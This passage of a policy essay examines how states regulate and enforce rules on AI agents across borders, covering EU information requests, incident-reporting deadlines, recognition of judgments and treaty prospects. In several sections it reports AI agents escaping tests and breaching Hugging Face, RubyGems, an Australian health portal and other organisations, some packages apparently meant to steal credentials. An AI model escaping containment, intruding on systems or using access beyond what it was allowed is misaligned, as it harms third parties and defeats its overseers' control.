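It is less clear whether anyone committed a crime. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) thinks that disabling safeguards on a capable model in an environment connected to outside networks could count as recklessness under the US federal hacking law. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* suggests that Britain's 1990 hacking law may not cover a company that negligently or recklessly releases a dangerous system. Such a gap could prevent extradition, because states usually extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both countries.

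### The EU's requests for information

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

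On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales, and can also fine a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request.

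### Whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Real-world testing is not exempt, but MLex (2026) observes that it is unclear how this rule applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He called it a stretch to treat an agent as in service because it had escaped. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Commission official's opposing view that the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

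The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An accidental escape fits that definition poorly, since OpenAI didn't intend to test anything on Hugging Face. The Commission's reading therefore suits the Act's purpose better than its wording, and a court could accept or reject it.

The Commission asked whether the breaches hit any organisations in the EU because its argument depends on an effect in Europe. Hugging Face is an American company, but it has an office in Paris, and the incident affected customers in the EU. Less is public about the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered. If all of them and their customers were outside the EU, the Commission would have a much weaker case over those breaches.

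It could then rely on the sale of the companies' models in Europe. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents might show that the companies had failed to do this during internal research. The argument is easier to make in OpenAI's case because its incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an internal model. LawAI contends that once Sol's involvement brought the incident under the Act, OpenAI had to report on every model that played a significant part, including the internal one. A regulator would find it harder to reach a breach that involved only unreleased models, although a developer's most dangerous models may be ones it never releases.

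### One incident and several reporting deadlines

Regulators can investigate only the incidents they hear about, so several laws require developers to report them. A single breach can start several clocks:

| Rule | What starts the clock | When the first report is due |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; within 5 days under the code for a serious cybersecurity breach |
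| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | Within 72 hours |
| GDPR | A breach of personal data that puts people at risk | Within 72 hours |

Suppose a developer learns at noon on Monday 4 January 2027 of an incident that meets the AI Act's definition and both American ones. It must report to New York by noon on Thursday, to the AI Office by Saturday if it has signed the code, and to California by 19 January. The code also requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The GDPR's deadline mainly concerns whoever holds the data, so after a hack like the one in July it would apply to the victim as well as, or instead of, the developer.

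However, the Hugging Face hack probably did not trigger California's reporting deadline. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires the model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so a similar hack in January might not have to be reported there either. California's law also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it isn't public whether OpenAI's internal model used that many. California's governor has ordered officials to recommend a better definition.

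The EU's definition of a serious incident also has a gap. It covers incidents that cause death or serious harm to health, disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights, or seriously harm property or the environment. Lawyers generally take "property" to mean physical things, and the incident at Hugging Face damaged nothing physical. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind the courts.

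OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* identifies two other incidents that the company did not report. In one, OpenAI's agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. In the other, in May, they flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages. LawAI describes some of the packages as attempts to steal users' credentials. OpenAI told the public that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the more serious claims. Independent researchers, not OpenAI, made the RubyGems incident public. OpenAI has not said whether it reported another incident, a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

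The AI Office in Brussels received a formal report about one American company's agents hacking another American company, while the authorities in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, arguably had no right to one. The AI Act lets the Commission share such reports with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement. Sharing them would be one of the easiest forms of cooperation, since the developer has already written the report.

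### Why European fines often go uncollected

The EU can reach OpenAI and Anthropic fairly easily, because both have offices in Dublin and many paying customers in Europe. Enforcement can be harder against a company that has neither, such as Clearview AI. This American firm built a face recognition database from billions of photographs on the web and sells access to police forces. Between 2022 and 2024, the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch data protection authorities imposed about €96 million in fines and penalties on it. Clearview said that it had no place of business or customers in the EU, called the Dutch decision unenforceable and did not pay.

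American courts would not have made the company pay the fine. Under an old rule that most countries follow, courts do not enforce fines imposed by other countries. The rule protects companies from having to pay whatever a hostile government demands, but it also means a fine works only if the company has something to lose in the country that imposed it.

Britain's data protection authority fined Clearview another £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it thought the activities of Clearview's clients, which were foreign police and security agencies, lay outside British data protection law. The Upper Tribunal disagreed in October 2025, holding that this exclusion protects foreign governments but not a private company that serves them. It also held that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people in Britain, even though its clients did the monitoring, and sent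 the case back to the lower tribunal.

The Clearview ruling could matter for agents, because a deployer can't escape British law just by having only foreign users. But the ruling concerned jurisdiction to prescribe, which is whether British law applies, and not jurisdiction to enforce. Even if the authority finally wins, it will still need to find Clearview assets from which to collect payment.

People in the United States have had more success. In March 2025, a federal court in Chicago approved a settlement that gives them a claim to 23% of Clearview's value, since the company could not afford a large cash payment. In Europe, the Dutch authority has considered holding Clearview's managers personally liable, and noyb filed a criminal complaint against them in Austria. Managers who want to travel to Europe might take personal liability or prosecution more seriously than a fine against the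 company.

### American resistance to foreign rules

Foreign regulators also face political resistance in the United States. A federal judge in California declared the French order against Yahoo unenforceable because it conflicted with the right to free speech. An appeals court threw out Yahoo's case in 2006 without deciding whether the order was enforceable. In 2010, Congress barred American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that give speech less protection than American law does.

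The disputes have since grown. In August 2025, the message board 4chan sued the British communications regulator Ofcom in Washington, arguing that Britain's online safety law could not bind it. Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 that October for failing to answer requests for information. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission had already warned American technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or security to satisfy foreign governments might break American law. In December 2025, the EU fined the social network X €120 million, and within weeks the State Department barred a former EU commissioner and four European campaigners from entering the United States.

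Most of these disputes are about speech. A rule requiring an agent to ask before it cancels an order restricts speech much less than a rule on what people may post, so American courts would have less reason to resist it. But the US government might still object if the rule fell mainly on American companies.

### Whether a judgment can cross the border

Private claims for compensation have an advantage over fines because foreign courts sometimes enforce the resulting judgments. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 was meant to make enforcement more predictable. It has been in force between the EU and Ukraine since September 2023 and in Britain since July 2025. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it.

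Under the convention, a court in one member state enforces a judgment from another if the case had one of 13 links with the state where the first court sits. For instance, the defendant may live there, or may have argued the case there without disputing the court's jurisdiction. For harm outside contract, the main link is in Article 5(1)(j), which has two requirements:

1. the claim arises from death, physical injury, or damage to or loss of tangible property;
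2. the act or omission that directly caused the harm occurred in the state whose court gave the judgment.

The German firm lost only money, so its claim would fail the first requirement even if the deployer were British. The Portuguese customers could not rely on the convention for claims about their data either, because it excludes privacy claims.

The second requirement is difficult even when the harm is physical. Suppose a British company's agent controls the heating in a German factory and makes a boiler burst. The damage is in Germany, but the convention's test is where the *act* occurred. The agent's software ran in Ireland, a user in Portugal had set its task, and the company had written its standing instructions in London. A German court could find that the agent acted in Germany when it turned up the boiler. A British court could find that it acted in Ireland and refuse to enforce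 the German judgment. EU law avoids this problem between member states because the place of the damage is enough.

States could solve much of the problem by adding a rule that an agent counts as acting wherever it directly changes something, such as a machine, an account or an order. The rule would also have to cover financial losses, at least up to a limit, to help the German firm.

Until then, the firm would have to ask a Delaware court to recognise the German judgment under state law. Delaware and many other American states have adopted a model law that allows recognition of money judgments but not fines. The foreign court must have had jurisdiction over the defendant. Under the model law, it had jurisdiction if, for example, the claim arose from business the defendant did through an office in the foreign country, or from driving a vehicle or flying an aircraft there. The model law does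 not list running an AI agent there as a basis for jurisdiction, but a court can accept other links to the country.

This gives the Delaware company a good reason to ignore the German lawsuit. Defending the case on the merits would usually mean accepting the German court's jurisdiction. If the company stayed away, the firm would win by default, but the company could later argue in Delaware that the German court never had jurisdiction. Fighting over this in two countries could easily cost more than €40,000.

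### What gives a state power over a foreign company

A state that cannot seize a company's assets can still threaten something the company wants, or act on somebody else within its borders.

A local representative gives the authorities someone to contact, but often nobody they can punish. The English High Court ruled in 2021 that people could not sue a company's GDPR representative for the company's own violations. Under the AI Act, a representative who thinks that a developer is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office, so the office gets a warning but loses its contact at the same time. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, does allow the authorities to hold the representative itself liable.

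A state can put pressure on a foreign company by cutting off access to its market, as Brazil did with X. In August 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block X after the company failed to name a legal representative. The court also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, another of Elon Musk's companies, and took money from them to pay X's fines. X named a representative and paid the remaining fines, and the court lifted the ban in October. These measures worked quickly, but they cut off more than 20 million users and penalized a company that was not responsible for the posts at issue.

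Less drastic orders can work against a company that wants to stay in the market. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and brought it back about four weeks later, with more information for users and a way for them to object to the use of their data for training. The authority had less success in January 2025 with the Chinese company DeepSeek, which answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people who already had it could keep using it. The European Commission now has a similar power over general-purpose models throughout the EU and can order a developer to restrict or withdraw one.

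Payment companies can be even more effective. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on the pornography site Pornhub after a newspaper reported on videos of abuse there. Within four days, the site removed most of its videos. Agents also depend on payment and hosting companies, and most need access to a developer's model, which the developer can cut off.

These companies may act on weak evidence. No court reviewed the decision on Pornhub, and many performers who had done nothing wrong lost income. For agents, a bank or cloud provider should have to act on an official order within hours, and the operator should have a right to a quick appeal. Without one, a competitor could shut down an honest company's agent with a false complaint.

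### Getting the agent's records

A foreign company's logs may be the most useful thing it holds, because without them nobody can show what the agent did or who told it to. Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-evidence rules have let a prosecutor or judge in one member state send an order directly to a service provider in another. The provider normally has ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency. The authorities can also order it to preserve data for 60 days while they prepare a full request. A provider that refuses without good reason risks a fine of up to 2% of its worldwide sales.

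The rules also cover foreign companies that offer services in the EU, wherever they store the data. Each company must name an office or representative there to receive the orders, and that office or representative shares liability if the company doesn't comply. This shared liability makes the office or representative much more useful than a GDPR representative.

Their limits are important for agents:

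- They apply only to criminal cases. A prosecutor could use them if somebody's agent hacked a German company, but probably not over the cancelled orders.
- For the content of messages, the offence must usually carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, though hacking and some other online crimes qualify anyway.
- They cover communication services, internet address services and services that store data for users. A cloud host clearly qualifies, while a company that only runs an agent might argue that it does not.
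- American law generally stops American providers from giving the content of messages to a foreign government unless that government has a special agreement with the United States. Britain has had one in force since 2022, and the EU began to negotiate one in 2019. A provider caught between the two laws can object, and a court then has to weigh them.

The German firm could also seek evidence through an American court. Under a federal statute, anyone involved in a foreign lawsuit can ask a court to order a person or company in its district to hand over evidence. The firm could use this to get the Delaware company's logs through a court in Delaware without first winning in Germany. The court may refuse or narrow the request, and the firm would need an American lawyer, but this is often easier than enforcing a judgment.

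All of this assumes the logs still exist. The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep them for at least six months, but that rule probably doesn't cover the agent in the example. States could require every deployer to keep a basic record of payments, cancellations and transfers of personal data for a year, which would cost little.

### When nobody knows who runs the agent

In all the cases so far, the authorities knew which company to write to. Several of the measures stop working if they do not:

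| Measure | Effect on an agent with no known operator |
|---|---|
| Fine or judgment for damages | Fails, unless somebody finds assets that belong to the operator |
| Local representative | Fails, because the operator has not named one |
| Ban on selling the agent | Mostly fails, because nobody may be selling it |
| Order to a payment company | Works if the agent uses an account that the company controls |
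| Order to a hosting company | Works until the agent runs somewhere else |
| Order for logs | May reveal the operator, if the customer gave the provider a true name or payment details |
| Block by the model's developer | Works only if the agent depends on the developer's own servers |

English judges have frozen stolen cryptocurrency in cases against "persons unknown", requiring an exchange to hold the money before anyone knew who the thief was. A victim of an anonymous agent could use the same method if the agent had moved money through an exchange that obeys English courts. It would not help someone whose data the agent had only deleted.

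Police operations against botnets, which are networks of infected computers, are probably the closest precedent for stopping such an agent. In August 2023, American and European authorities took over the servers of the Qakbot botnet and removed its software from infected computers, of which they had found more than 700,000 worldwide. They announced no arrests, and by December criminals were sending out a new version of Qakbot. Shutting down an agent's servers could fail in the same way, since its operator would need only a copy of the model and a new place to run it to start the agent again.

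The hardest case is an agent that runs an openly available model on a private computer in a country that refuses to cooperate. No developer or hosting company can shut it down, and no foreign court can have the machine seized. States can then only protect the likely victims, for instance by having banks and large platforms refuse important transactions from unregistered agents.

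## Why states have agreed on some rules and not on others

Many of the gaps in enforcement and compensation would shrink if states had the same rules for agents, or accepted each other's. In older fields, they have managed this for some matters but not for others:

| Field | What states harmonised | What stayed national | What made states agree | Where agreement broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Conditions for licences and minimum capital, mainly within the EU | Most supervision, and the money to cover failures | Access to one large market with a common legislature | Who pays when a bank fails abroad; lenient licensing |
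| Vehicles | Technical requirements, and acceptance of approvals | Traffic law and most rules on compensation | Car makers avoid repeated tests | The United States kept self-certification; detailed rules lag behind new technology |
| Aviation | Safety standards, registration and compensation for passengers | Permission for airline routes; compensation on the ground | No airline could fly abroad without other states' consent | Political disputes; trust in the 737 MAX's certificate |
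| Personal data | Rights and duties within the EU, which many other countries partly copied | Surveillance by intelligence agencies | Companies wanted European customers and their data | American surveillance law |

### Shared gains and conflicts over cost

Political scientists distinguish rules from which every state gains from rules that benefit some states at the expense of others. Stephen Krasner showed in 1991 that negotiations often involve both kinds of interest. States negotiating over radio frequencies and satellites mostly agreed that they needed common rules but disagreed about which ones, and the more powerful states tended to get the rules they wanted.

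Suppose a treaty on AI agents would save each of two countries €10 million a year in legal costs. Companies in the first country sell most of the agents, and the treaty would make them pay €100 million a year to victims in the second. The first country would lose a net €90 million a year and the second would gain €110 million. The first would sign only if staying out cost it more than €90 million a year, for instance because its companies would lose customers in the second.

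This explains much of the table. States harmonised technical requirements, which benefited most of them, and mostly kept control over who pays. The main exception is compensation for air passengers, where the airlines also wanted a uniform rule.

The record of UNCITRAL, the UN commission that drafts model laws and treaties on trade, also gives some support. More than 170 states have joined the 1958 New York Convention on enforcing arbitration awards, which lets businesses from every member state collect what they win. By contrast, two conventions on liability, one from 1991 for operators of transport terminals and one from 2008 for sea cargo, had not come into force when UNCITRAL (2026) updated its overview in September. Two of its conventions on financial matters had not come into force either, so disputes over liability are not the only thing that stalls a treaty.

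The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1998 that expecting an agreement to last can make bargaining harder, because a state that will live with a rule for decades has more reason to hold out for better terms. A treaty on compensation for harm caused by AI agents might therefore be easier to conclude if its limits started low and states could revise them after five years.

### Reciprocity, borders and the number of regulators

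Reciprocity can hold an agreement together without a court, because each state can retaliate if the other breaks it. This works well in aviation, where Japan could refuse to recognise German pilots' licences if Germany refused to recognise Japanese ones. It works poorly for data transfers, since the EU judges other countries' laws by its own standard and offers little in return. Agents look more like data in this respect, because American companies make most of them. A European threat to exclude American agents would be serious, and the United States could not match it by threatening to exclude European ones.

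Control of a physical border also helps. A state can stop a car at the port or search an aircraft after it lands, so foreign companies have to take its rules seriously. But this control isn't essential, because states have harmonised many rules for finance and data, which cross borders electronically. There, a state acts on a bank or data exporter in its own territory. For AI agents, it could act on payment companies and cloud providers in the same way.

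Another theory is that a few regulators who know each other can agree more easily than a hundred governments. In the best example, central banks and supervisors from about a dozen rich countries agreed on bank capital rules through the Basel Committee in 1988, and more than 100 countries later adopted them. But the theory cannot explain why 193 states belong to the Chicago Convention. A small group may matter most when regulators have to trust each other's judgement, as with the medicine inspections. Few countries can test an advanced agent, so a small group could at least start working on tests together.

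### The pull of a large market

The pull of a large market, as in the Brussels Effect, fits data protection best and also explains why European states wanted financial passports. It is a poor explanation when the governments of two large markets prefer different rules. Daniel Drezner argued in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that global standards usually take hold only when the great economic powers agree, and that rival standards develop when they don't. The United States, for example, has a large enough market to keep its own system of car standards.

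The EU and the United States both have large markets and currently disagree about how much to regulate agents. On Drezner's theory, they would adopt rival standards where they disagree, and other countries would follow one or the other. But he would also expect them to agree where neither has much to lose.

Conflict over cost explains more of the cases in the table than the other theories, and the desire for access to a large market explains when a state accepts a cost anyway. The evidence is fairly weak, because the table covers only four fields, all chosen because states cooperated in them. Attempts to harmonise AI law are a further test of both explanations.

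### The UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting

UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. That December, the UN General Assembly recommended that all states consider it, in a resolution passed without a vote (*Model Law on Automated Contracting*, 2024). A model law binds nobody until a state enacts it, and each state can change the text.

The text that UNCITRAL (2025) published with its official guide covers contracts that people or companies form or perform through a computer system that can act without a person reviewing each step. Most shopping agents are systems of this kind.

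Article 5 prevents a court from treating a contract as invalid solely because no person reviewed the steps that led to it. The same applies to a single act, such as an offer or a cancellation. A court can still reject the contract for another reason, such as another law requiring a person to take part.

Article 7 links the system's act to a person in two steps:

1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act it was, that procedure applies.
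2. Otherwise, the act belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose.

A court would consider all the circumstances to identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the act. The person need not have known about the act, and cannot disown it merely because the result was unexpected. The guide describes automated systems as tools "with no independent will or legal personality". The drafters left the word "decision" out of Article 5 to avoid suggesting that software can make one.

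Article 8 protects people from some of their agents' mistakes. Suppose a seller's agent offers lamps at €0.20 each instead of €20. The buyer cannot rely on the offer if the seller could not reasonably have expected it and the buyer knew, or should have known, that the seller did not expect it. The parties can agree on a different rule.

In the running example, Article 7 would probably attribute the cancellation of the Portuguese owner's own orders to the owner, who had set the agent to work and stood to benefit, and the owner could not avoid this by blaming the agent. But Article 7 leaves the legal consequences to other law, so it would not determine whether the owner owes the €40,000 or has a claim against the Delaware company that supplied the agent.

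### Who has adopted the Model Law

No country appears to have enacted it yet. UNCITRAL's September overview has no column for it, and the commission's report on 2025 does not list it among the model laws that six countries enacted that year (UNCITRAL, 2026). By comparison, UNCITRAL counts 88 states with legislation based on or influenced by its model law on electronic commerce, though that law dates from 1996.

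The newer law may spread indirectly. In September 2025, the Commonwealth, a group of 56 countries, launched a model law on digital trade. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* explains that the model law is meant to help members adopt UNCITRAL's recent texts, including the one on automated contracts.

Slow adoption of the Model Law matters only if national laws differ on whether an AI can make a binding declaration. Kerstin Kern argues in *From Code to Consent* that they do, and that these differences hinder the use of AI in cross-border trade. But many courts would probably reach the same result as Article 7 without it, as the tribunal in the Air Canada case did for a chatbot. This makes the Model Law easy to accept but gives parliaments little reason to adopt it quickly.

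Standard contract terms could spread faster because no parliament has to approve them. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft set written for the European Law Institute, which had not approved it as of May. ICLRC's *Notes from UNCITRAL* (2026) reports that UNCITRAL told its staff in July to work with the institute on such terms. The European Commission is also setting up an expert group on contract templates, according to *Experts to advise on AI-automated contract templates sought by EU Commission* (Bertuzzi, 2026). These terms would help businesses that deal with each other regularly but cannot bind a stranger whom an agent harms.

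### What the Hague Conference has done

The Model Law does not determine which country's law applies to an automated contract. Writing that rule would be a natural task for the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), whose 93 members negotiate treaties on courts and applicable law. HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026) lists open questions, such as where the parties to an automated contract are located and what links the contract to a country if the contract has no clause on applicable law.

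So far the HCCH has only monitored AI. In March 2026, its members told the staff to continue and to report back in 2027, according to the HCCH's *Conclusions & Decisions* (2026). Any work beyond monitoring, such as drafting rules, would need a separate decision. The HCCH has limited staff and gives priority to digital currencies, carbon markets and digital tokens.

Another of its projects could help with disputes over agents, though it isn't about AI. A working group has drafted a convention on parallel proceedings, in which courts in two countries hear the same or related disputes. If the German firm sued the Delaware company in Germany while the company asked a Delaware court to declare that it owed nothing, such a convention could help settle which court should go first. Members will decide in 2027 whether to take the draft further.

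### The EU's AI Liability Directive

On 28 September 2022, the European Commission proposed the *AI Liability Directive* (2022) to make it easier to prove claims for harm caused by AI. The proposal covered claims outside contract that depend on fault.

The first was access to evidence. If a victim had enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court could order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing the damage. According to the European Parliament's summary, the court had to limit the order to what was necessary and protect trade secrets. Under the draft text in ETO AGORA's *AI Liability Directive*, if the company disobeyed the order, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove, unless the company showed otherwise.

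The second was a presumption about cause, explained in the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022). If a victim showed that somebody had broken an obligation relevant to the harm, and that a causal link with the AI's performance was reasonably likely, the court could presume that the breach had caused the damage. The defendant could rebut this, for example by proving that something else was the cause.

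According to the law firm WFW, the presumption applied to systems that were not high-risk only if the court found it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the link. Suppose the Delaware company had left out a legally required check before cancellations. The German firm would have had to prove that omission, and then persuade the court that it was excessively difficult to prove what the omission had caused. It could not have used the directive to get the company's records, because the agent is probably not high-risk. The directive also would not have changed the German rule on purely financial loss, because it harmonised some rules on proof and left each country to decide which losses count.

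### Why it fell and who wants it back

The Commission's staff redrafted the directive in July 2024 to fit the final AI Act, but the member states still did not agree on it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year. In October 2026, Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council" and no prospect of agreement soon, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). The Commission also withdrew the proposal as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

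Critics also suspect American pressure, though it was probably not the main cause, because the proposal had stalled before President Trump returned to office. The announcement came in the same week as Vice President Vance's speech in Paris against European regulation, and the Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak has urged the Commission to stop scrapping rules to please Trump.

Conflict over cost is part of the explanation, since making claims easier to prove would have made companies pay compensation more often. However, in 2024 the same governments had approved the revised Product Liability Directive, which is stricter in some ways. Many may have thought one new liability law was enough.

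The breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models revived the debate. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how it divided the parties that support the Commission's president. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, wants the directive back. Van Sparrentak wants a liability law that also covers testing and development, which would be a significant change after the Hugging Face hack. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation.

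Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, argues that the Act is insufficient because a fine can punish a company without compensating anyone. He is right, and the Product Liability Directive does not compensate companies or cover purely financial losses. Reviving the old proposal would not cover those losses either. A new law would have to include at least some financial losses, and governments would probably resist that part most.

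### The Council of Europe's convention and the UN dialogue

States have found it easier to agree on general principles. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted a binding convention on AI in May 2024. The EU, Britain and the United States were among the first to sign that September, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025.

Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention must ensure that public authorities use AI in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and that people can seek a remedy for serious violations. For private companies, each state can either apply the convention's duties directly or address the risks in some other way. The United States had pushed for this flexibility, which made the convention easier to sign but left national rules less uniform. The convention needs five ratifications to come into force,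 including three from Council of Europe members, and was not in force by the end of 2025. It would do little for the German firm, whose loss is commercial.

The UN's two new bodies have a wider membership and less power. According to Just Security, one is a scientific panel of 40 experts that is to summarise research on AI, and the other is a Global Dialogue on topics such as human oversight. The UN planned to hold the dialogue's first two meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and in New York in 2027.

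Some European politicians want much more. In the October debate, the German Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky proposed a binding treaty with the United States and China, modelled on arms control. Axel Voss, a German conservative, proposed mandatory tests, liability rules and international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A shared fear of catastrophe could persuade rivals to accept burdens they would refuse if the only problem were cancelled orders. But such a treaty would mainly cover the most capable models, leaving most everyday disputes over agents to other law.

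### The fight over American state laws

Politicians in the United States have been arguing over whether to harmonise AI rules across the country. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have stopped US states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that part on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws they considered burdensome. It also asked for a proposed federal law that would override state ones. The order could not repeal any state law by itself. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois added its audit requirement in July 2026.

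Supporters of an override argue that 50 sets of rules are especially hard on start-ups, and that one state should not set policy for the whole country. Opponents, who include Republican governors and attorneys general, object to losing state protections before Congress has passed anything to replace them.

A federal law with its own safety requirements would give the EU a single American authority to deal with, which could make mutual recognition much easier. A federal law that overrode US state laws without setting such requirements would also make the law uniform, but it would leave foreign regulators with even less American supervision to rely on.

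### Whether different rules are a failure

When countries have different rules, a deployer has to pay lawyers in every country where its agent acts, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Gaps between the rules may matter more than this duplicated legal work, since they could leave the German firm with nothing.

Still, nobody knows yet which rules for agents work best. In 1932, the American judge Louis Brandeis defended letting a single state try "novel social and economic experiments" without risk to the rest of the country. California's ban on blaming the AI, Illinois's audits and China's identity system are such experiments, and other countries can copy whatever succeeds. Early harmonisation could spread a mistake everywhere. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add rules on general-purpose models during negotiations.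 They have since had to postpone the high-risk rules, and correcting a treaty among 100 states would have taken much longer.

National rules are also easier for voters to change. If Germans think their law protects companies too much, they can elect a different parliament, but they have little influence over a UN committee. The economist Dani Rodrik argues more generally that countries cannot fully combine deep economic integration, national sovereignty and democracy. He would give up some integration to keep the other two.

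These are good reasons to let countries differ on how agents treat their own residents, but they are weaker when the harm falls abroad. Brandeis assumed that the rest of the country would not bear the risk, but an agent that follows lenient Delaware rules can cause losses in Germany, whose residents have no vote in Delaware. Other countries also learn little from an experiment unless somebody measures the results, and few states publish comparable figures on incidents with agents.

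Differences between countries' rules are a problem mainly when one country's choice burdens another, or when companies face incompatible duties with no corresponding public benefit. Countries don't need the same rule on whether an agent may give legal advice, for instance, but they would gain from recording an agent's identity in the same format.

### Which topics look ripest for agreement

If conflict over cost is the main obstacle, the best topics to start with are those where no country loses much:

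| Topic | Who would bear the cost | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Validity and attribution of contracts made by agents | Almost nobody, since many courts would probably decide the same way already | Good, because the text exists |
| A common format for identifiers and logs | Deployers, who would have to change their software | Good, provided that states need not reveal who owns an agent |
| Sharing reports of serious incidents | Companies that would prefer to keep them quiet | Fairly good between states that trust each other with secrets |
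| Accepting tests of whether an agent stops or asks first | Authorities that answer for another country's mistakes | Fair, if laboratories get matching results |
| Where an agent acts, for the purpose of enforcing judgments | Companies that would lose more cases abroad | Uncertain |
| Compensation for strangers | Mostly the countries that sell agents | Poor, unless a large market requires it |

The topics that would help the German firm most tend to come last in this list. A common log format would make its claim easier to prove, but only the last two topics deal directly with getting the €40,000 from the Delaware company. States could link the first and last topics by requiring both an identifier and insurance for access to a large market. American companies would then have a reason to accept compensation rules that their government might never sign as a separate treaty.
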